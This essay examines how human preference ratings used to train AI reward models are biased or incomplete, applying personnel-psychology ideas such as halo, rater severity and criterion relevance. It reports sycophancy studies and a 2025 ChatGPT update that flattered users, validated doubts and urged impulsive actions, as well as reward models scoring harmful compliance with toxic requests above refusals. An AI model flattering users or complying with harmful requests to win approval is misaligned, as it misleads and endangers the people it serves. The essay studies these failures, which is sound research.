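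Agreement between raters was modest. For the 371 cases with at least two raters, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish computed quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These figures somewhat understate how well the raters agreed. On accuracy they gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time, but so many of the scores were 7s that chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, which lowers kappa. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe, and rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale.

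The adjustment changed the ranking of the systems. On raw averages, the best language model was T5, which had learned from human-written summaries. Another model trained the same way came second, and the larger of the two leading models trained with human feedback came third. After the adjustment, those two models ranked above all the others and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that severe raters, including rater 10, had scored the larger one.

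This result is suggestive, but there are reasons to doubt it. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a harsh rater would lower every system's average by about the same amount, and severity alone could hardly reorder the systems. The change in ranking must come from the remaining imbalance in who rated what, from raters' different use of the scale, or from the way the researchers fitted the model. They fitted it separately for each system because the data couldn't support a single model for all of them. A Rasch scale has no natural zero, so scores from separate fits are comparable only if the scales share a reference point, such as a fixed severity for each rater. Here the same rater's estimated severity varied between systems, and some estimates came from few ratings. Many summaries also had only one rater. The researchers call the work a proof of concept.

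The Rasch model also cannot detect halo. It assumes that all four items measure a single underlying quality, and the data seemed to support this. The four scores rose and fell together closely, with an average internal consistency of 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish count this in favour of their model. But a single factor behind supposedly different dimensions is also one of the standard signs of halo in the articles that Saal and colleagues reviewed. A fluent summary can leave out the main event, and if raters who enjoyed the fluency also gave the summary high marks for coverage, the model would treat the fluency as quality.

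### What a comparison removes

RLHF mostly relies on comparisons rather than scores, and simple subtraction shows what difference this makes. Write the score that rater *j* would give response *i* as

score = q_i − s_j + w_j f_i

where q_i is the real quality of the response, s_j is the rater's severity, f_i is the amount of some surface feature in the response, such as length, and w_j is the weight the rater gives that feature. If she compares responses A and B, her choice depends on the difference between the two scores:

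difference = (q_A − q_B) + w_j (f_A − f_B)

When a rater compares two responses, her severity cancels out because she is equally severe towards both, but a preference for a surface feature such as length can still affect her choice. Suppose response A is one point better than response B, B is 200 words longer, and the rater gives 0.6 points for each extra hundred words. A's net advantage is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 points, so by the Bradley–Terry formula she chooses A 45% of the time. Without the preference for length, she would choose A 73% of the time.

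The weight each rater gives to length is the average weight plus a personal deviation. Averaging over many raters roughly cancels the deviations but leaves the average weight, so a reward model that fits the labels well will learn something close to quality plus the average weight times length. Length has no effect on a comparison only when both responses are equally long.

Comparison also deals with some of the other classic effects. A rater choosing between two responses cannot default to the middle of a scale, unless the form allows ties. Halo and liking still affect the choice, since one response can make a better general impression than the other. Personnel psychologists found a similar advantage in forced-choice forms, on which a supervisor picks the description that fits an employee best instead of giving a score. According to McNeal, these forms produced less leniency than direct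 ratings, but reviewers thought the gain too small to justify the effort of building them. AI developers can use comparisons to remove severity with little extra effort.

How much comparison helps depends on how much of the error is severity. McNeal cites a 2015 study of managers' ratings in which raters accounted for 50% to 71% of the variance. About half of that came from raters who were harsher or kinder to everyone, and half from their reactions to particular people. If people who rate AI outputs are similar, comparison removes about half of the variance due to raters. This may understate the remaining error, because the analysis counts any bias that all raters share as a real difference between managers.

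### What raters' choices favour

By 2023, researchers had documented some tastes that raters share. Singhal and colleagues found that preference labels correlate with response length, and Sharma and colleagues studied *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Both groups began with a feature they already suspected. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues looked for features without choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that here breaks the difference between two responses into a few recurring features. They then had a language model describe each feature in words, and estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

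They applied this to seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. A simple formula using the features improved on chance by about two-thirds as much as a trained reward model did, although only four features on average were active in any pair. Formatting had large effects. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, headings, lists and bold type raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In a dataset called Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered that chance by 48 percentage points.

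Raters in some datasets also favoured confident answers. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset, responses lost 14 points for expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question, and raters favoured direct advice over clarifying questions by 7 points. On Reddit, definitive, unqualified answers gained 8 points. But in PRISM, whose raters discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, definitive opinions lost 8 points. Jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, and less likely in HH-RLHF.

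These reversals complicate the idea that all raters share one fixed bias. The average weight on a feature depends on who the raters are and what they were doing, so a developer who combines datasets also combines their raters' preferences. The weights also vary within a dataset. Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of Community Alignment's raters preferred paragraphs to lists, while the majority strongly preferred lists. A reward model that gives each response the same score for everybody will still learn to favour lists.

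All of these are correlations. One of the largest effects in Community Alignment was a loss of 34 points for responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. This probably wasn't because the raters didn't care about the environment, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions, so the raters were right to mark those responses down. But a reward model could learn from these ratings to penalise the topic itself, even in answers where it is relevant.

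### Whether people want these features

Defenders of the ratings can object that much of this "contamination" is what people want. Lists are easier to scan. A longer answer often contains more information, and someone who asks for advice may reasonably prefer a clear recommendation to a string of qualifications. If so, a reward model should favour these features.

Researchers can test this objection by varying the feature while holding the content fixed, the kind of experiment Nisbett and Wilson thought necessary for studying the halo effect. If raters choose long answers only because those answers contain more information, they should not prefer a version padded with empty phrases.

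Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran this experiment for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to increase one feature, for example by turning "strengthens muscles" into "muscular fortification through resistance training". Because rewriting can change a text in other ways, they had GPT-4o rewrite the result again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

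People liked lists even when the content was the same, and the reward models chose the list at about the same rate. This supports the defenders, at least for lists. Jargon and vagueness gave the opposite result. The reward models picked the jargon-laden or vague version much more often than people did, and they disagreed with the majority of the human judges on more than half of those pairs. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) and clearly positively with a strong reward model's choices (0.36).

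The jargon result fits poorly with the view that raters are to blame. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when just one of two responses contained jargon, raters preferred it only 54.4% of the time. A plausible explanation is that jargon often accompanies expertise, and raters chose the expertise. The reward models then scored jargon higher even where it added nothing. In that case the criterion (the ratings) is mostly sound and the predictor (the reward model) is at fault, so cleaning up the ratings would not fix the problem.

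Some of the disagreement in this experiment is probably noise. The reward models and the human judges chose the flattering version at similar rates but disagreed on 41% of individual pairs. People were split about evenly on flattery, and a majority vote of three judges is not very stable when opinion is that close. Comparing overall rates therefore gives better evidence of bias than counting disagreements on individual pairs. The questions were also short, in English and limited to one exchange.

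Comparing answers that differ in one feature but have the same content can show that the feature sways raters, but not whether it should. Raters might choose lists because lists help them understand an answer, or because lists look organised. To tell which, a researcher would also have to measure something else, such as how much readers understood and remembered from each version.

Sometimes people want a feature that developers have decided not to provide. The largest effect that Movva and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena was against refusals, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the strongest cases, one chatbot had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had complied. Voters who asked for something harmful preferred the response that complied. Their votes accurately record what they wanted, and are contaminated only relative to an ultimate criterion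 that includes safety. A reward model trained on the votes picked the safe response in 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for random guessing. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, the figure rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere. Since they changed only the labels, this is direct evidence that the reward model learns raters' preferences from the labels.

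### Dialect

A reward model can also penalise a feature that its raters never judged. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. They used published rules to translate 1,843 RewardBench examples from mainstream English. All 17 models became less accurate at picking the better response, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. For a request in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal above a reply that gave the number, but it reversed that ranking for the dialect version.

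The models also gave the translated responses lower scores than the originals, and they scored mainstream replies higher even when the user's message was in dialect. The translation may explain part of this. In an earlier test of the translation rules, speakers of the dialect found that the rules preserved meaning well but rated the naturalness of the results only 3 out of 5, so the lower scores might reflect clumsy text. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. Those texts were mostly social media posts without any prompt, which isn't what reward models normally score. The evidence for the loss of accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that reward models generally score the dialect lower.

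Raters' choices probably did not teach the models either pattern. Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in preference datasets. When both responses in a pair are in mainstream English, the dialect term cancels in the subtraction, so the rater's choice contains no information about it. More likely causes are unfamiliarity with the dialect and tendencies that the underlying language model learned before it was trained on ratings. Raters could still be biased against the dialect, as earlier research found among people who label text for offensiveness, but datasets without the dialect can't show this.

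Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A reward model that prefers replies in standard English may therefore suit some of these users, but their preference could not justify scoring replies in the dialect less accurately.

### Flattery and the ChatGPT update

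The best-known failure of a chatbot trained on human approval was flattery, yet flattery looks like a minor problem in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues. People chose the flattering version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, though general-purpose chatbots acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI later acknowledged that many used it for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus.

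Besides adding the reward signal based on users' clicks, OpenAI had worked on the chatbot's memory of past conversations and on fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. OpenAI says that the clicks are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift towards them. In some cases memory also made the flattery worse. Because OpenAI released the changes together, we can't tell from the episode how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

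OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. But none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured it, and the people who tried out the model by hand were not specifically told to look for it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear from early use. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and later withdrew the update. It has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

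Flattery may have had a weak effect on ratings in the experiment and a strong one in ChatGPT because the raters in the experiment were not the ones being flattered. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid participants to read replies to opinionated questions that a language model had made up, such as one suggesting that modern art is lazy. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering reply is judging praise of her own ideas. If that is the reason, hired raters will understate the problem, and feedback from users will be more contaminated than theirs, even though it seems closer to what people really want.

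Clicks also don't cancel out a user's harshness as comparisons do, because each click rates a single response. Users who seldom click contribute almost no data. OpenAI does collect side-by-side preferences from users when it tests a new model, but the two replies differ in many ways at once. To measure how much flattery affects users' preferences, OpenAI would have to show them two replies to their own questions with the same substance and flattery in only one.

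## The view that disagreement between raters is information

People who hold the first two views treat disagreement between raters as error. On the third view, raters often disagree because they know or want different things, and averaging their ratings discards what they know. If one supervisor watches an employee deal with clients and another watches her manage deliveries, they may rate her differently and both be right.

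### Splitting a rating into its parts

*Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variance in ratings among its sources. Each source's share is a *variance component*. Suppose two supervisors, Kim and Lee, rate two employees, Ana and Ben, on a seven-point scale:

| | Ana | Ben | Rater's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
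| Lee | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Employee's average | 5.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Kim gave Ana a 7, and the overall average is 4.5. The ratings Ana receives average 1 point above that, and so do the ratings Kim gives. Adding both points to the overall average gives 6.5, and the remaining half point is specific to the pairing of Kim and Ana. With hundreds of employees and raters, a researcher can estimate how much each of these effects varies.

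Larger studies also include raters in different positions, such as supervisors and peers, and several dimensions of performance, such as teamwork and customer service. Ratings of AI responses have the same components:

| Component | At work | In ratings of AI responses |
|---|---|---|
| Person rated | Everyone rates Ana highly | Everyone rates the response highly |
| Rater | Kim is generous to everyone | One rater gives everything a high score |
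| Person and rater | Kim rates Ana higher than other people do | One rater likes this response more than others do |
| Person and position | Ana's peers all rate her higher than her supervisors do | Doctors all rate the response higher than patients do |
| Person and dimension | Everyone thinks Ana is better with customers than at teamwork | Everyone finds the response accurate but cold |

The third view is mainly about the pairings. Kim's extra half point for Ana could be a slip, favouritism, or a sign that Ana works better for Kim, and a single rating can't show which.

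In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues estimated the variance components of supervisors' ratings for two groups of British managers. In the first group, about half of the variance in overall scores came from the managers and the rest from components involving the raters. The reliability of these ratings is 0.50 if all the rater variance is error, but 0.69 if 38% of the systematic rater variance reflects real differences in what supervisors saw.

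The 38% figure is a guess. It is one estimate, from assessment centres, of how much rating variance comes from candidates doing better at some tasks than at others. Jackson and colleagues offer it only as an approximation, and nobody has shown that it also applies to disagreement between supervisors.

### What a hiring test can predict

Most applicants take a hiring test before they meet the people who will rate them. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Selection tests work better than we think they do* that a test therefore can't predict whether a particular supervisor will be harsh or will dislike an applicant. They estimate that only about 25% of the variance in ratings is due to the person rated, and they want to judge tests by how much of that 25% the tests explain.

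A test that correlates 0.20 with ratings explains 4% of their total variance, since 0.20 squared is 0.04. Foster and colleagues think a test could explain only 25% of that variance. Dividing 0.04 by 0.25 gives 0.16, so on this calculation the test explains 16% of the variance it could explain, which is four times the original 4%.

Sackett, Putka and Hoffman (2024), in *Same as it ever was*, reply that the 25% includes only what raters in every position agree on across every dimension. Peers and supervisors see different parts of an employee's work. In the data that Foster and colleagues relied on, the pairing of employee and rater's position accounted for another 20–27% of the variance. Earlier research found that ratings from different positions correlate differently with personality tests, ability tests and assessment centres, which suggests tests can predict some of this variance too.

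Adding up every component that recurs across raters, Sackett and colleagues put the predictable share at 67.7% of the variance between employees. It drops to 52.5% if they also count differences between individual questions on the form as error. The choice of share changes the result for the same test considerably:

| Predictable share of the variance | Share of it that the test explains | Equivalent correlation |
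|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 0.40 |
| 52.5% | 7.6% | 0.28 |
| 67.7% | 5.9% | 0.24 |

Oh and Le point out that Foster and colleagues' calculation is the ordinary correction for attenuation, with a reliability of 0.25 and the result squared. The two sides are therefore arguing about reliability, and squaring makes their difference look larger.

For ordinary validation studies, Sackett and colleagues have the better argument. When both raters are supervisors, what they agree on already includes whatever supervisors see and peers do not. Their figure of 67.7% is also close to the reliability of 0.65 that recent meta-analyses found for pairs of supervisors.

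But a test can predict ratings without predicting performance, as the call-centre interview did by picking up likeability. If Ana's peers all rate her highly because she is fun at lunch, that is a stable difference between positions, and a personality test might predict it. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their 25% can likewise include biases that supervisors share. So none of these percentages measures how much of a rating is about performance.

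### Three psychiatrists

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, looked for this kind of disagreement among experts who rate AI. They wrote messages from imaginary people with mental health problems and collected 360 responses to them from four language models. Three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then separately scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm.

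The reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI can do. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would require averaging the scores of about 10 psychiatrists for active listening and 42 for boundaries.

Jafari and colleagues' figures show that the psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, although the paper says they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On a five-point scale, the average deviation between their scores was 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for responses about ADHD. The gap between the most and least disputed subjects was only 0.14 points.

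In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores overall. B cared most about whether it would lead the user to seek help. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, and gave the lowest scores.

The interviews also showed why agreement on boundaries was low. C gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, so C gave 92% of the responses a 2. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that A gave a 4. The average of these two scores is 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's standard.

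This is good evidence that very low reliability can have an intelligible cause. A panel of 42 psychiatrists would produce a stable average, but the average would depend on how many of them shared C's standard. Jafari and colleagues conclude that neither more raters nor more practice would settle such disagreements.

There are reasons to be careful about the wider conclusion. The reliability figures count differences in the raters' severity as error, and much of the disagreement on boundaries is a nearly constant gap between A and C. If the psychiatrists had compared pairs of responses, that gap would have cancelled out, and C's standard would have mattered only when one response contained the reminder and the other did not. Jafari and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, which was −0.203 for boundaries. They take this to mean that when one psychiatrist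 scored a response high, the others scored it low. But a constant gap between raters can also make alpha negative, and the positive reliability of 0.087 fits that explanation better.

The paper is also inconsistent about its harm scales. It describes 5 as the best score for every quality in its method, but treats C's high scores on the harm scales as signs of greater harm in its results. If 5 was the best score, C found the responses less harmful than the others did, which doesn't fit the description of C as the strictest judge throughout.

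Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent their profession, and with only one person per outlook, the study can't separate the outlook from that person's habits. Each psychiatrist rated each response once, so we don't know whether they would have given the same ratings a month later. The interviews came after the ratings, and people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made, as participants did when Wu showed them the response they had rejected.

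*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested whether raters' backgrounds explain their disagreement. It had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. The prompts' content explained 27% of the variance in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed the traits to combine. For example, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones.

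Li and colleagues argue that disagreement between raters is more than noise. Raters' traits have real effects but explain little of the disagreement. AI models tailored to individual raters predicted their ratings better, which suggests that people have stable habits that their demographics don't reveal. Some of that improvement may come just from learning how severely each person rates.

### How pooled labels become an election

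A reward model usually learns from all the raters' pooled labels, with no record of who made each choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or income. They prove that fitting a reward model to such labels by the Bradley–Terry method ranks responses by *Borda count*, an old voting rule that scores each response by its average share of the vote in comparisons with other responses. The proof assumes unlimited labels, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

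Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to resign from a job. Response A is a two-line answer, B adds a short sample letter, and C adds several paragraphs of career advice. Sixty per cent of raters want brevity and rank the responses A, B, C. The other 40% want the letter above all and would rather have too much advice than too little, so they rank them B, C, A. The shares of the vote are then:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
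|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Response A beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, but the reward model gives B the highest score. B may well be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. However, B scores higher than A only because C was among the responses.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% who favour A falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. Hired raters have little reason to do this, but organised groups of users might.

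The Borda count also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about it and 20% gain 20 units. The average user gains 3.2 units, but 80% of the labels favor the response that omits the grant, so a reward model scores the response that mentions it 1.4 points lower.

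A student who needs the grant makes the same choice whether it is worth 2 points to her or 200, so a better algorithm can't recover the size of the benefit from her choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone are not, in general, enough to rank responses by their average benefit. They also prove that the ranking is correct if hidden differences affect every response in the same random way. The noise view assumes something close to this, but the assumption fails in the Pell Grant example because income matters for only one of the responses.

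Weighting people by how much they care could let a small group with extreme preferences decide how the chatbot treats everyone else.

### One criterion or several

If raters judge by different standards, a developer can score each standard separately. Employers likewise choose between a single composite criterion and several separate ones. Sackett and colleagues give the example of task performance, or doing the job itself, and contextual performance, which includes helping coworkers. A researcher who counts only what the two have in common loses what is distinctive about each.

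Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens when a developer pools two criteria. In HH-RLHF, raters judged half of the pairs by which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response:

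| Labels used in training | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on both sets of labels traded one criterion against the other, though nobody had chosen how much weight each should get. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores, so that conflicting labels produce a wide range. When they judged responses by the bottom of the range, the better of two versions scored the harmful response higher 13.4% of the time and was 66.2% accurate on helpfulness. This shows that information about conflicting labels can be useful. But the conflict came from the raters' instructions, so the experiment is better evidence about mixing criteria than about mixing people with different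 values.

A form with several scales may not measure several criteria. In the study by Jackson and colleagues, differences between performance dimensions explained less than 3% of the variance in overall scores. The psychiatrists' scores for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91, although a severe harm can be unlikely. Such results could come from a halo effect or from a real correlation between the qualities.

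Another approach is to tell the reward model which criterion to use. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, analysed 10,794 comparisons of chatbot responses to creative and everyday requests. Two people checked 50 of the pairs and found both responses acceptable in over 92% of them. When both responses are acceptable, a user's vote may reflect her taste more than their quality.

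Jia and colleagues then had GPT-4o suggest criteria that would favour each response. The criteria favouring the winners did not differ clearly from those favouring the losers. For instance, some users chose the longer response and others the shorter one. This result is suggestive, but GPT-4o guessed the criteria, and the users never stated their reasons.

The team trained reward models that receive a criterion along with the request and the responses. The best model picked the response that a given criterion favoured 97% of the time. GPT-4o had written each criterion after reading the same two responses, so the test shows that a reward model can follow a stated criterion but gives less evidence about whether users would state criteria that match what they want. When the team ranked chatbots by opposite preferences about length, the two rankings were nearly reversed, with a rank correlation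 of −0.83.

Someone eventually has to combine the criteria, because an employer either hires an applicant or doesn't, and a chatbot has to give one answer. Keeping the scores separate until then lets a developer choose the weights deliberately and change them later. With pooled labels, the weights depend on which raters and instructions produced the dataset.

### Whether raters have preferences at all

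This view assumes that raters who disagree have preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many do not. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people often gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer only because someone had asked.

Ghafouri and colleagues divide labels into four types. A *non-attitude* is a response from someone with no preference. A *constructed preference* is one a rater forms on the spot from whatever seems important. A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the task or from a rater misreading it. The fourth type is a *genuine preference*, which may still be unsettled.

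If a difference of at least 15 points out of 100 between one person's ratings of two similar items counts as inconsistent, then 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

Both figures include differences that a consistent rater could produce. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses, and a rater can reasonably score two different responses differently. The PluriHarms comparison covers only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs, so some of the 240 differences come from raters noticing this.

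The three remaining pairs in PluriHarms, which Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, are a fairer test. Raters scored the two prompts in a pair within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, one rater gave 100 to one request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. The average scores for those two prompts also differed by 15 points, so their wording may not have been as equivalent as it seemed. One researcher made all the judgements about which prompts were equivalent.

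For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the response and the chatbot were all the same. One person had greeted a chatbot with "Hello", received an ordinary greeting in return, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified the cases as follows:

| Type | Cases | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 |
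| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 |

These percentages describe only cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. Ghafouri and colleagues also classified the cases themselves, and they called a case a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine anyone having a stable preference about it. They put all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk in that category and cite this as support for their classification, but it mostly follows from the rule they used. A rater who scored the greeting 10 may have been tired of greetings or clicked carelessly.

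One claim is that inconsistency biases the ratings. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If inconsistent raters are also more permissive, averaging will not cancel their errors.

The measure of inconsistency is doubtful, however. Each person in PluriHarms rated each prompt only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme. Suppose five prompts about fraud range from mild to serious. A rater who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 would look less consistent than one who scores them all between 95 and 100, but may be the more careful judge.

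Strict raters also have less room to vary because their scores are already near the top of the scale, which could explain part of the correlation. Ghafouri and colleagues divide each person's variance within a theme by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. This corrects for people who use little of the scale overall, but not for people who reach the top only on the most harmful themes. By this measure, most raters varied less within themes than expected by chance, which the researchers regard as a sign of stable preferences.

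The paper also overstates the effect of removing inconsistent raters. Its abstract says that this shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but 13.2 is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The abstract also says that removing these raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. To test this, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and recorded whether most of them scored a prompt above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two results, although no developer would keep only the inconsistent raters. Li and colleagues also designed nearly two-thirds of the prompts to be borderline, which makes verdicts unusually easy to reverse. Leaving out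 a random half of the raters would reverse some verdicts too.

These numbers are weak evidence for the argument, but it is still an important objection to the third view. If a rater has no preference, her labels are close to random. They are ordinary noise in a pooled reward model, but a developer who builds a separate reward model for each rater to respect their differences would be treating that noise as personal values.

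### Telling the explanations apart

Having raters label the same pairs twice, a few weeks apart, would show how much of their disagreement is stable. Suppose raters make the same choice both times on 80% of pairs, while two different raters agree on 65%. If the developer shuffles the order of the responses, these rates correspond to correlations of 0.60 and 0.30. Roughly 30% of the variance in choices is then common to all raters, another 30% is stable but personal, and the remaining 40% is noise. If raters agreed with each other as often as with their own earlier choices, there would be no personal part to preserve.

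The psychiatrist studies and PluriHarms can't provide this comparison, because each rater rated each item only once. PRISM contains repeats, but Ghafouri and colleagues classified only the repeats whose scores differed.

Stable disagreement can still come from different readings of the instructions. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another to mean emotionally supportive, and a third to mean practical. Each will be perfectly consistent, so repeating the question can't reveal the misunderstanding. The developer would have to define the word and collect the labels again:

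| Source of disagreement | Same rater, same pair, weeks later | After the developer defines "helpful" |
|---|---|---|
| Different values | Usually makes the same choice | Raters still disagree |
| Different readings of "helpful" | Usually makes the same choice | Raters mostly agree |
| No preference | Chooses almost at random | Still chooses almost at random |

The psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries may combine the first two sources. They would probably agree on whether a response says it comes from an AI, but might still disagree on whether it has to say so. A "no preference" option would help identify the third source, since survey answers change markedly when people can say they don't know. Developers could also check whether raters' choices predict which responses they use in practice.

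Jackson and colleagues propose having every supervisor rate employees in each of several work settings. If two supervisors disagree only because one saw Ana with clients and the other saw her managing deliveries, they should agree once each has seen her do both. Any disagreement that remains comes from the supervisors themselves.

None of these designs shows which rater is right. Suppose one rater in five rejects a response about medication because she is a pharmacist and can see that the dose is wrong. She makes the same choice every time, and she still disagrees with the others after the developer defines "helpful". From the labels alone, she would appear to have different values from the majority. Someone would have to check the dose to learn that she is right.

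## The view that ratings leave out what matters most

The fourth view holds that deficiency is the worst fault in ratings. When the pharmacist rejects a response with a wrong dose, her objection appears in the labels. If the developer had not hired her, every rater might have preferred the response, and their agreement would have looked like good evidence for it. Collecting more labels, adjusting for biased raters or keeping each rater's scores separate can't fix this, because the labels don't contain the missing information.

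### Immediate, intermediate and ultimate criteria

Robert Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, sorted criteria by how close they come to the real goal, and he used the same division in his 1949 textbook. The 1947 work is about the psychologists who selected aircrew for the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War. An *immediate criterion* is the first measure to become available, such as whether a cadet passes primary flight training. An *intermediate criterion* comes later and is usually closer to the job. The *ultimate criterion* is the goal itself. For a bombardier, this meant hitting the target with every bomb in combat. But a bombardier also had to fire a gun, so Thorndike expected most ultimate criteria to have several parts.

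A rating is never an ultimate criterion in this scheme, even if a superior officer gives it in a combat zone. The air force wanted men who fought well, and a commander's opinion was only an indication of that. The same division works for a chatbot that gives advice:

| Criterion | Combat pilot | Chatbot's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Passing primary flight training | A rater's choice after reading two replies |
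| Intermediate | Gunnery scores in later training, or a commander's rating in combat | The user's own rating a month later |
| Ultimate | Performance in combat | Whether the advice left the user better off |

Thorndike cared more about a criterion's relevance than its reliability, because a larger sample makes up for low reliability but not for low relevance. When relevance is low, a test can correlate strongly with the wrong thing. For instance, a vocabulary test might predict grades in gunnery school well and still be useless for picking gunners who hit enemy planes.

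### What the pilot tests predicted

The National Research Council describes a case in which psychologists compared an early criterion with a later one. Between 1926 and 1935, about 61% of the army's air cadets failed flight training, although all had two years of college and had passed a strict physical examination. By late 1941 the army planned to produce 30,000 pilots a year. Army and navy psychologists built tests to pick cadets who would finish advanced training, and used finishing it as the early criterion for validating the tests.

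By this criterion the tests worked very well. The army sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their scores, and just over 70% of them failed. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed, compared with 24% of those in the highest.

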